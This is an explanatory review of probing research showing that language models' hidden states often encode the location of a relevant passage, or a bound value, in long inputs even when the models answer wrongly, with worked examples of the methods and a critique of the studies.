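# Probing evidence that language models encode where relevant passages lie yet answer wrongly

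## Hidden states, probes and answers missed in long inputs

Language models sometimes miss a fact in their input, and they tend to miss more as the input grows. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states can often still identify the passage containing the missed fact, or the fact itself. The method requires access to those states, so the groups have used open models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

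*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample prompt from its tests, made up of thirty short documents and a question about who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The target passage is a list of physics laureates, which states that the 1901 prize went to Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The other twenty-nine documents cover related subjects, such as Asian Americans in science, and do not contain the answer. Lu and colleagues took the vector of numbers that the model had computed at the end of the prompt and fed it to a classifier, called a probe, that predicts the number of the target passage. If the list is document 15 and the model names the wrong physicist, the probe can still output 15.

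### From tokens to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Lu and colleagues probed), and each layer adds something to each vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. Some papers call it the residual stream at that point, because it is a running sum of what the layers have added.

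Information moves between tokens through attention heads, and each layer has many of them. For the current token a head computes a query vector $q$, and for every token $i$ up to that point a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It scores each token by $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

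The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. Long inputs make it harder for one token to get a large share of the weight. If one token scores 5 and a hundred others score 0, that token gets 60% of the weight. If ten thousand others score 0, it gets 1.5%.

In the models discussed here, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. The question usually follows the documents, so the model computes the documents' hidden states without access to the question. The last token of the prompt comes after both, and the model uses its final hidden state to produce the first word of the reply. Most probing studies therefore examine the hidden states at that token.

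The model produces that word by multiplying its final hidden state by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. The logit lens applies the same output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. Lu and colleagues used it to track the probability of the correct answer's first token from layer to layer. The logit lens needs no training, but it can show only information that a middle layer already holds in the format of the output.

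### Linear probes

A linear probe can find information in other formats. It is a linear classifier that researchers train on hidden states, with the model frozen, to predict a label such as the number of the target passage. For a hidden state $x$ and possible labels $1$ to $C$, the probe has one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ per label, and gives label $c$ the probability

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot x + b_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

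A small example has three documents and a hidden state of only two numbers, $x = (2, 1)$, whereas real hidden states in Llama 3 8B have 4,096. The weight vectors are $w_1 = (0, 1)$, $w_2 = (1, 0.5)$ and $w_3 = (-1, 1)$, and all constants are zero. The scores are then 1, 2.5 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 12.18 and 0.37, which add up to 15.27, so the probabilities are 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02, and the probe predicts document 2. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives the true label. The loss for this example is 0.23 if the true label is document 2 and 1.73 if it is document 1.

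A probe with thousands of weights per label can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand training examples, including a random one. Probe accuracy is therefore meaningful only when measured on inputs held out of training. Lu and colleagues trained and tested their probes on separate sets of documents.

Researchers usually train one probe per layer and then choose which layer to report. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the reported accuracy. If 32 probes have learned nothing and each guesses independently among eleven labels on 100 test inputs, they will average 9%, but the best will score around 15% by luck. With thousands of test inputs, the inflation shrinks to a percentage point or less. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on a third set of inputs, the validation data, and then measuring only that layer on the test data.

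The 9% is the chance baseline, which depends on the number of labels, and this can differ from the number of documents. Lu and colleagues used thirty documents in their test but placed the target at only eleven positions (1, 3, 6 and so on up to 30), so a random guess is right one time in eleven. If some positions occur more often than others, the baseline is the share of the most frequent position.

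Beating chance is a weak test of a probe, and *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two stricter measures. In the first, a control task, researchers train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels and report how far the real probe outperforms it. The paper adopts the second, which replaces accuracy with the number of bits by which the hidden state reduces the probe's uncertainty about the label. In the three-document example, the uncertainty before seeing the state is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. If document 2 is the target, 0.33 bits remain afterwards, a gain of 1.26. Averaged over inputs, this gain still distinguishes layers whose accuracies are all close to 100%.

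In the following cases, the relevant comparison is between probe accuracy and generation accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model's own output is right. These two averages don't determine how often the probe is right when the model is wrong. If the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the probe is right on 90, the probe must be right on at least 30 of the 40 questions the model gets wrong. If the probe is right on only 65, that minimum drops to 5. Error-conditioned probe accuracy, which is probe accuracy on the inputs the model answers wrongly, is a better measure because it counts these cases directly.

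A probe only reads a hidden state, and it can detect information that the model never uses. Activation patching and steering change the state to test whether the output changes. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, for instance one it answers correctly and one it answers wrongly. They copy a hidden state, or the output of one attention head, from the first run into the same place in the second, then run the remaining layers. If the logit of the correct answer rises, the copied state affects the answer. Steering replaces a hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ during the run, where $v$ is a chosen vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of inputs.

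### Lost in the middle, then and now

The probing work began as an attempt to explain a failure that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had measured from models' outputs in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. They surrounded that passage with others that a search system had ranked as most relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. Then they moved the answering passage to different positions and counted how often the correct answer appeared in the output. The results with twenty passages were as follows; the last column gives accuracy with no passages.

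| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points between the first position and the tenth, where it was slightly lower than with no documents. The other curves are flatter, and only some have the U-shape the paper is known for.

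Liu and colleagues also tested models on a task with almost no language. The input was a list of up to 300 key-value pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the value for one key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the requested pair was in the worst position. That model's accuracy rose to 100% when they put the requested key before the list as well as after it. This fits the point about word order above, since the model could now compare each pair with the key as it processed the list. The same change made little difference on the document questions, so the order of question and text cannot be the whole explanation.

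Newer models have closed most of the gap on such questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the twenty-document test on 500 questions per language. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, their smallest model, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most curves still dip slightly in the middle. But 2 points is about ten questions out of 500, and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, found that small question sets can hide or exaggerate the effects of document order. The results of DeepSeek's models varied even less by position when they reasoned at length before answering.

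Li and colleagues made the task easier by surrounding the target with random documents instead of closely related ones. This probably explains part of the improvement but not all of it, because Liu and colleagues also tried random documents, and the older models still did worse with the target in some positions than in others.

In longer inputs, the effect of a fact's position depends on the model. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and tested inputs up to each model's full limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash (one million tokens) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (128,000) retrieved stated facts almost perfectly from any depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the U-shape found in earlier work, with lower accuracy in the middle than at either end, and it got only about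 half the questions that required an inference right when the facts were in the middle.

Position matters most when the surrounding text resembles the target. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a school mathematics problem from the end of the input to the middle. When the surrounding text consisted of solved problems, three of the four newest models they tested stayed within 6 points of their accuracy at the end, at a length of 64,000 tokens. When it consisted of unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. Each figure rests on only 50 problems. Zhang and colleagues allow that the competing questions may have distracted the models, which is a narrower fault than insensitivity to the middle of the input. Their oldest and smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 90% to 4% among solved problems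 at only 8,000 tokens.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the weakness comes from the architecture. It derives a disadvantage for middle positions in deep transformers before any training, and reports that the first hundred training steps increase it. If this argument is right, the flat curves of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that later training can overcome the disadvantage, at least for single facts. Researchers have mostly probed small models, which remain the most vulnerable.

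### Location, content and answer

"The model had the information" can mean at least three things. In the Nobel example, a hidden state may encode the location of the target passage (document 15), its content (the 1901 prize went to Röntgen) or the answer to the question. The content and the answer are the same here because the question asks for what the passage states. They would differ if the question asked how old the first laureate was when he won. The passage supplies his name and the year 1901, but working out the answer, 56, also requires his birth date and a subtraction, so a hidden state could encode the passage's content without encoding the answer.

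A hidden state can also encode a passage's location without its content. A correct location probe is evidence that the model has compared the question with the documents and registered where the match is, but the same hidden state need not contain the name Röntgen. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that a model might register the location and still fail to use the text there in its answer.

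Ju and colleagues made up four passwords for "the president's laptop", had ChatGPT write 100 passages in support of each, and gave Llama 2 models one passage at a time followed by a question about the password. Probes on the hidden states at the question's tokens predicted which of the four passwords the passage contained. Because each input had only one passage, the experiment could not test whether the models encode where a relevant passage lies. The chat versions of Llama 2 also gave the right password 98% of the time, which left few wrong answers to explain.

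One location probe works for every question in a test because its labels are document numbers, which stay the same whatever the question is about. A probe for content or for answers needs a closed list of possible values, such as four passwords, and open-ended questions do not have such a list. Lu and colleagues decode location. Later studies look at bindings, which are associations stated in the input, such as a name and the task assigned to it, and decode the value itself.

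## Key-value lookup and multi-document questions: the first probing result

Lu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University took both tasks from *Lost in the Middle*. The main text of their first version, from June 2024, covers only Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An October revision added Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, with a third model, Gemma-7b-it, in an appendix. The conference version of November 2024 lists Muhan Gao first, so the paper is also cited as Gao et al.

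### Two tasks, eleven positions

In the key-value task, each prompt contains 100 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, such as 7f666c61-573f-4212-a0a9-6f90d487cd4a, and the requested key appears only after the list. For the document task, the researchers shuffled 29 distractors (documents without the answer) and inserted the target passage at a chosen position.

Both tasks use eleven target positions, which in the key-value task are pairs 1, 10, 20 and so on to 100. The researchers repeated the procedure 10,000 times, creating one prompt per position each time, for 110,000 prompts in total. They then trained one linear probe per layer on the last token's hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, each probe has 11 × 4,096 weights and 11 constants, or 45,067 parameters.

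This design rules out some shortcuts. Each question or key appears equally often at all eleven positions, so its wording gives no hint about the label. In the key-value task, only a match with the requested key distinguishes the target pair from the others. A probe on the last token can therefore beat the 9% chance baseline only if the model has compared the pairs with that key. In June, Lu and colleagues did not yet mention the separate training and test sets.

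A probe may be able to find the target passage without any match between question and text. In the sample prompt in the appendix, the target passage begins at the start of a sentence, while one distractor begins mid-sentence ("and pursued through a unique method"). If this difference is common in the dataset, the model could encode which document differs from the others before it processes the question. A simple control would keep the same documents and ask a question that a different one answers, but the paper does not include this control.

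Lu and colleagues trained each probe ten times from different random starting points and show the spread as error bars. These bars are a poor measure of how certain the results are, because the training loss of a linear probe has no separate local minima, so ten runs on the same data should end with nearly the same probe. The choice of questions matters more. The 10,000 random draws use each of the 2,655 questions from *Lost in the Middle* about four times, so the 110,000 document prompts amount to far fewer than 110,000 independent tests. *Mixing Matters* (2026), which uses the ten-document version of these questions, handles this better by keeping the ten prompts for each question together and resampling whole questions to compute its confidence intervals.

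### Probe accuracy and generation accuracy

For each target position, the paper plots generation accuracy against peak probe accuracy, the probe's accuracy at the best layer. It describes these curves in the text but doesn't list their values.

| | Key-value pairs | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Items per prompt | 100 | 30 |
| Distance between neighbouring labels | 10 pairs (9 at the start) | 3 documents (2 at the start) |
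| Peak probe accuracy | Almost perfect at every position | Above generation accuracy at every position |
| Model could answer from memory | No | Yes |

In the key-value task, there is always a layer whose probe identifies the target's position almost perfectly, but the models' answers are less accurate. Lu and colleagues call Gemma's gap notable and compare it to Mistral's. In the document task, the probes are also more accurate than the answers at every position, but they are probably not near-perfect at all of them. In a follow-up with 30 to 50 documents, Lu and colleagues kept only the target positions where peak probe accuracy exceeded 60%, to limit the effect of outliers, which suggests that some positions fell short.

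The researchers named the pattern "know but don't tell", and the October version attributes the wrong answers to positional bias. That explanation fits their curves poorly, because the probe is ahead of the model even at the first and last positions, where positional bias should help the model. Positional bias could explain why the size of the gap varies by position, but something else must cause the gap to appear at every position.

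The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. All three show the pattern, so it is not limited to one developer's model, but this is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

### What the two averages imply

Lu and colleagues write that the key-value probe works even when the model answers wrongly or says that the input does not contain the key. But they report the probe's accuracy only as averages over all trials, not separately for the trials where the model failed.

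As in the earlier example of 100 questions, the averages still set a lower limit. Let $p$ be the share of trials on which the probe is right, $g$ the share on which the answer is right, and $b$ the share on which both are. Since $b$ cannot be larger than $g$,

$$P(\text{probe right, answer wrong}) = p - b \ \ge\ p - g.$$

Dividing by the share of wrong answers, $1-g$, gives a lower limit on error-conditioned probe accuracy:

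$$\frac{p-b}{1-g} \ \ge\ \frac{p-g}{1-g} = 1 - \frac{1-p}{1-g}.$$

The last expression depends only on the ratio of the probe's mistakes to the model's. If the probe makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, it must be right on at least 90% of the questions the model gets wrong.

For the key-value task the limit is strong. The paper reports that the probe on Llama 3 reaches perfect accuracy at layer 13. With $p = 1$, the limit equals the model's entire error rate, whatever that rate is, and the probe is right on every wrong answer. If "perfect" or "almost perfect" means 99%, the result depends on $g$. The following values are illustrative:

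| Probe right ($p$) | Answer right ($g$) | Right probe, wrong answer: minimum share of all trials | Minimum error-conditioned probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 39% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| 55% | 50% | 5% | 10% |

The second row shows that even a near-perfect probe gives a weaker guarantee when the model rarely errs. The last row provides no evidence, because a random guess among eleven labels would be correct in 9% of the cases where the model answers wrongly.

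The document result could resemble any of the last three rows, since the paper's text establishes only that $p$ is larger than $g$. At a position where the probe barely passes the 60% filter and the model answers half the questions correctly, the probe could be right on as few as 20% of the questions the model gets wrong. The share could also be much higher, up to 100% in every row of the table, but the two averages are not enough to determine it.

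The inequality also assumes that both shares come from the same trials. The paper gives neither the size of its test set nor the number of prompts behind the generation curves. If the two samples differ but come from the same pool, the limit still holds apart from sampling error, which matters only where the gap is small.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) avoids the problem by counting the wrong trials directly, and reports a figure only for models with at least 30 expected wrong answers in the test set.

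### Position and answer are different targets

Lu and colleagues concede that the probe and the model had different tasks, and several details of the experiment made the probe's task easier.

The labels in the key-value task are coarse, so the probe has to distinguish pair 50 from pairs 40 and 60 but not from pairs 49 and 51. A hidden state that encoded only "about halfway through the list" would be enough for perfect probe accuracy, whereas the model must pick exactly one pair. If attention were spread over pairs 47 to 53, the probe would be right, but the model might copy a neighbour's value. Researchers could test this by placing targets at all 100 positions, or by checking whether the models' wrong answers tend to be values from nearby pairs.

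The probe also reads only the state that produces the first token of the reply, but an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits takes many tokens. For each later token, the model computes new hidden states and has to find the right place again. If a value took 24 tokens and the model copied each with 99% accuracy, it would get the whole value right only 79% of the time. Most of those errors would occur on later tokens, so they would not show whether the model used the location encoded in the state that the probe read.

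In the document task, the state that the probe reads at the end of the prompt can lack the answer even when nothing has gone wrong, because the model may not be about to give the answer yet. When Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to 1,000 prompts, the average probability of the correct answer's first token peaked at roughly one in ten thousand. One likely reason is that chat models often open with other words, such as "According to the documents". Another is that the tokenizer may encode the same name differently after a space.

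Unlike the model, the probe chooses from a closed list. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of scoring key-value lookup, one that lets the model generate text freely and one that takes the value in the list with the highest probability. With free generation, values outside the list and off-task replies also count as errors. The second method would be fairer in a comparison with a probe, which cannot indicate that the key is missing. Scores also depend on format, because a space after the last word of the prompt changes which tokens the model has to produce.

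*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives an example of a matched comparison between a probe and the model's answer. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict which of nine sentences is the injected one. The model's answer is whichever label from 1 to 9 has the highest logit at that same token. Both choose from the same nine options and so have the same chance baseline, which makes a difference in accuracy easier to interpret.

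The equivalent for Lu and colleagues would be to ask the model for the document's number. But a poor result would be ambiguous, because *The Position Curse* (2026) finds that models are systematically weak at retrieving list items by position, which is a separate ability from finding them by content. Key-value lookup only requires finding items by content. A model can match the key and copy the value next to it without using the pair's position in the list. The position that the probe decodes may therefore be a by-product of the lookup, and later layers may not use it.

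*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tests whether models answer better when told where the relevant documents are. Each question requires two documents, and a sentence in the prompt gives both document numbers. This sentence should change accuracy little if the model already had the locations in a form it could use. A rise in accuracy would mean that the model either had not found the documents or had found them but could not use that information. A location probe on the same prompts could distinguish these two cases.

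### Choosing the layer and training on labels

Lu and colleagues report the probe's accuracy at the best layer, which they chose after seeing the accuracies. Their test set was probably large, so this inflates the result only slightly if they chose one layer for the whole task. Choosing a separate best layer for each target position is riskier, because the accuracy at position 1 counts only prompts whose target is at position 1. A probe that always outputs "1" would score 100% there and zero at every other position.

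Taking the best layer separately for each position can give a high "peak accuracy" even when the probes have learned nothing. Suppose the probe at each of 32 layers always outputs a single label, chosen at random from 11. Each probe has an average accuracy of 9%, but the chance that at least one of them always outputs a given label is $1-(10/11)^{32}$, or 95%. The average peak accuracy would therefore be 95%.

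The paper's layer analysis records a separate peak for each position, and the main comparison may do the same. Using separate peaks cannot explain the key-value result, because accuracy reaches 100% at a single layer. It is also unlikely to distort the document result much, because most positions peak around layer 18. Measuring the accuracy of one fixed layer across all positions would settle the question.

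Later studies choose the layer more strictly. Ravulapalli and colleagues choose it using validation data. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) exclude one of their older plots from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) probes models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. It selects the layer using a different group of questions and also checks two layers fixed in advance, where probe accuracy still exceeds 91%. The models' own answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. Although the task is different, this result shows that a large gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy can remain without searching for the best layer.

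The probe also had the advantage of labelled data. Researchers fitted it on many prompts with known positions, while the model got one instruction and no examples. The key-value test used new identifiers, so the probe could not have learned anything about them from the labels, but it did learn which directions in the hidden state correspond to which positions. The model's later layers had no such training, so part of the gap may come from the probe being trained for this exact task. Fine-tuning the model on the same training prompts, with the correct values as targets, would show how much of the gap remains when both are trained for the task.

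### Answers from memory and misgraded answers

Random identifiers cannot be in a model's training data, so a correct value in the key-value task must come from the prompt. The multi-document questions are about real-world facts, and a model may already know from training, for example, that Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

Correct answers from memory raise $g$ and so shrink the gap between probe and model. The lower limit $p-g$ remains valid, but $g$ no longer measures how often the model used the passage. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) deals with this by testing the same questions with no evidence, with the supporting passages alone and with the full input. It then places the full-input score on a scale between the other two:

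$$u = \frac{g_{\text{full}} - g_{\text{none}}}{g_{\text{target only}} - g_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 35% of questions correctly with no documents, 85% with only the target passage and 60% with all thirty documents. Then $u$ is (60 − 35)/(85 − 35) = 25/50, so the model gets half the benefit the passage could provide.

A second complication in the example is that the model fails 15% of the questions even when the target is the only document. If it fails the same questions with thirty documents, they make up 15 of the 40 points of error. A probe could locate the target in all of these cases, and they would count as "know but don't tell", although the model's difficulty is with the passage or the question rather than the length of the input. *Mixing Matters* includes both controls, a prompt without the target and a prompt with only the target. It also finds that reordering the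 distractors changes average accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so the random shuffling in Lu and colleagues' prompts is a minor concern.

Knowledge learned in training can also cause wrong answers. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Unseen*, find that this knowledge has more influence on a model's output as the input gets longer. A model might locate the right passage, as a probe would correctly show, and still give a wrong answer it had learned in training. The error would then come from a conflict between the passage and the model's stored knowledge.

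Grading is another weak point of the document task. A reply counts as correct if it contains the correct answer string, so if the only accepted string is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", then "Wilhelm Röntgen" counts as wrong. Every correct answer marked wrong lowers $g$ and widens the gap, so misgrading 5% of trials this way would account for half of a 10-point gap. The opposite error also occurs, since a reply that lists several physicists passes if Röntgen is among them. Li and colleagues still used exact matching for the newer models they tested in 2026.

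*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a worse consequence of rough grading. If a crude rule labels answers as correct or incorrect, a probe trained to predict those labels can pick up a signal that the rule itself created. Lu and colleagues' probes avoid this problem because their labels are positions that the researchers set themselves. Grading errors can distort only the generation curve, and in the key-value task they should be rare.

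### Tests on newer models

The closest later studies change the label, the task or both, so they extend the first result more than they replicate it. The original key-value test may also be too easy for current models. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, describe long-context models as nearly perfect on standard retrieval tests, but found some basic cases that models solved only with enough written reasoning. When a model makes almost no mistakes, the probe would have to be almost flawless for their average accuracies to show a gap between them.

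Repeating the experiment would therefore require harder inputs, such as the competing mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues used. At 32,000 tokens, moving the target problem to the middle lowered the scores of their four newest models by at most 2 points when the surrounding text was neutral filler, but by 14 to 42 points when it consisted of other unanswered problems. Such inputs would produce enough wrong answers to measure the probe directly on failures, at least in models whose hidden states researchers can access.

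*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a task similar to the document task. Before the model replies, a linear probe reads one layer and predicts whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question, insufficient or contradictory. The probe worked across 16 models, with accuracy up to 91%. As in the 2024 experiment, the label describes the documents, not the answer. The result supports the broader idea that hidden states contain an assessment of the evidence, but it doesn't show that they encode where the evidence is.

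*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) uses images of documents as inputs. Across many of its tasks and models, probes on the last token were more accurate than probes on image or text tokens, and those on image tokens were mostly near the 50% chance level. This supports Lu and colleagues' decision to probe the last token, though the evidence comes from a different kind of model.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) probes for the correct answer itself, rather than its position, on trials where Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-2-2b chose a wrong one. This avoids comparing a decoded position with the model's answer, or having to infer anything from averages.

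## Long-distance binding: the right value decoded on wrong answers

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe can recover the requested value when the model chooses a wrong one. It reports probe results for only one model, Qwen2.5-3B.

### Two lookup tasks

In the two-key task, a prompt might begin with `KEY1 = [apple]`, followed by filler, `KEY2 = [banana]`, more filler, the question `What is KEY1?`, and the start of the answer, `KEY1 = [`. The model should continue with "apple". In the reassigned-key task, a single key receives three values in turn, such as alpha, beta and gamma, and the correct answer is the first.

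Each value is a short English word that the model's tokenizer encodes as one token, so the first token of the reply is the whole answer. This avoids the problem that long identifiers caused in the earlier key-value test. For each prompt, the researchers compare the correct value with its competitors and 48 other words, about 50 candidates in all, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

The filler in the main experiments is designed to cause errors by repeating the competing value twelve times at regular intervals, so "banana" appears thirteen times in the prompt and "apple" once. The paper reports distance as the number of filler tokens, $k$, but its template has $k$ tokens in every gap, so the requested value would be about $2k$ tokens before the question in the two-key task and $3k$ in the reassigned-key task. Even so, these inputs are short, and Qwen2.5-3B fails on all of them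 at $k = 1{,}024$.

### Two kinds of error

A wrong output can be one of the other candidates, or it can be something else entirely, such as a punctuation mark. Karim and colleagues distinguish these cases with two margins. Let $z(x)$ be the logit of token $x$ at the end of the prompt, $C$ the set of candidates and $V$ the correct value:

$$\text{gate margin} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

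$$\text{value margin} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

The output is right exactly when both margins are positive. Suppose the right answer, "apple", scores 14, "banana" scores 16 and the best token outside the candidates scores 15. The gate margin is then 1 and the value margin is −2, so the model outputs "banana". If the outside token scored 17 instead, the gate margin would be −1, and the researchers would say that the model had not entered answer mode. They would count this only as a gate error, although the model would still rank "banana" above "apple".

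At 256 filler tokens, wrong candidates made up 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors in the two-key task and 82% in the reassigned-key task. These shares depend heavily on the filler. When the filler was a single repeated token, 79% of the two-key errors at 256 tokens were failures to enter answer mode, and at 1,024 tokens all of them were.

The repeated competitor cannot be the only cause of the errors either. At 128 filler tokens, the model answered 99.9% of two-key prompts correctly when the filler contained the competitor, but only 3% when the filler was a single repeated token.

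Sometimes the logits are enough to identify the right value without a probe. In a third task, which assigns a single value to one key, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right output on 6.5% of prompts with 128 repeated filler tokens, but the correct value had the highest logit among the candidates on 99.6% of those prompts.

### The probe on wrong answers

For each condition, Karim and colleagues ran 800 prompts and trained the probe on half of them, including prompts that the model answered correctly. They then measured its accuracy on the wrong-candidate errors in the other half. They report three fixed layers, which avoids inflating the results by picking the best one. At the embedding layer the probe scored about 2%, as expected, because every prompt ends with the same opening bracket. The results for the middle and final layers are below, and the last column gives the expected score for naming one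 of the stated values at random.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's answer right | Probe, layer 18 | Probe, final layer | Any stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% | 50% |
| Reassigned key | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% | 33% |
| Reassigned key | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33% |

The 74% comes from about 205 errors, so its margin of error is roughly 6 points either way. Guessing at random among all candidates would score 2%, which is far lower. The final layer matters here because the model computes its logits from that same vector, and a different set of linear weights would have picked the right word from it.

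But the right value also becomes harder to decode as distance grows. When the filler doubles, probe accuracy falls by nearly half in the two-key task and by about two thirds in the reassigned-key task. If the hidden state still encoded the value clearly and the model failed to use it, the probe should stay accurate while the answers fail. Some of the decline may come from the probe's training, because with 400 training prompts and around 50 words, each word is the right answer only about eight times. Even so, the results fit better with the hidden state encoding the value less clearly over longer distances.

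The 2% baseline is also too low. Each prompt states only two or three values, so a probe that detected only which words appear as values, and not which key each belongs to, would be right half or a third of the time. Ravulapalli and colleagues use this stricter baseline in their own tests. Only the 74% result clearly exceeds it, so the other three, though well above 2%, are not evidence that the hidden state encodes the binding.

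The low scores on the reassigned key fit another of their results. When a later instruction overwrote a binding, their probe's accuracy on wrong answers was also close to the stricter baseline.

The paper gives two accuracies for what looks like the same test. Qwen2.5-3B answered 20.0% of the two-key prompts correctly in the probing experiment and 10.7% in the experiment that classified errors, both with 256 filler tokens and 800 prompts. The difference is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. The paper's only explanation is that the candidate words can vary slightly between experiments.

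Small changes may matter a lot at this length, because accuracy drops from 99.9% at 128 tokens to 0.3% at 512. The 74% comes from the same steep part of the curve, so a different choice of words could change it noticeably too.

### The value stated first

In both templates, the correct answer is the value stated first. In two-key prompts, KEY1 always comes before KEY2, and the question is always about KEY1. The probe could therefore reach 74% by decoding the first value in the prompt, even if the model had not connected that value with KEY1 or processed the question. In the reassigned-key task, the question asks for the first value, so decoding it is not a shortcut in the same sense, but the probe still cannot show that the word "first" in the question had any effect.

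Other work makes the shortcut plausible. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) finds that models encode the order of entities and their attributes in a small set of directions in the hidden states, and that changing the hidden states along these directions changes which attribute the model binds to which entity.

Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that, after a question about a list of facts, the last token's state encodes the requested fact's position in the list. Zhou averaged the change in this state when the question switches from the fact at one position to the fact at another, then added that average to the state for a new list of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the fact at the new position in 84% of cases, while random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. The first fact was the easiest to steer the model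 to, so results for first values may not apply to later ones.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, also found an advantage for first values. They tested 39 models on lists that gave each category, such as "musical instrument", several values in turn, and asked for either the first or the latest. With three values per category, the models recalled the first one 94% of the time on average. Every model did better overall on questions about first values than on those about latest values.

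Karim and colleagues attribute many of their models' wrong-candidate errors to the opposite tendency, a bias towards recent values. The results may differ because they used small models and put decoys in the filler. Small models also did worse in Chattaraj and Raj's test, where Llama-3.1-8B recalled 59% of first values.

A simple fix would be to ask for KEY2 in half of the prompts and check that the probe's prediction changes. Ravulapalli and colleagues ran this kind of control in a different binding task. There, the probe on Qwen2.5-3B decoded the right value in 22% of the cases where the model answered wrongly, against a baseline of 12.5%.

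*Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a more extreme gap in very small models. The correct shape could be decoded almost perfectly, while the model answered with the shape from the wrong slot on up to 87% of the inputs where the two differed. The paper subtracts the accuracy of a control-task probe to guard against memorization. But the correct shape in this test is always the one on the right, so the probe that decodes it could use a similar shortcut.

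### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues also express the gap as mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(V;X) = H(V) - H(V \mid X)$$

Here $H(V)$ is the uncertainty about the correct value, and $H(V \mid X)$ is what remains after observing $X$. With $M$ equally likely candidates, $H(V) = \ln M$, or 3.91 nats for $M = 50$. One nat is 1.44 bits.

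The available information is $I(V;X)$, where $X$ is the last token's hidden state. The used information is $I(V;Y)$, where $Y$ is the candidate with the highest logit. The model computes $Y$ from $X$, and processing cannot add information about $V$, so the used information cannot exceed the available information.

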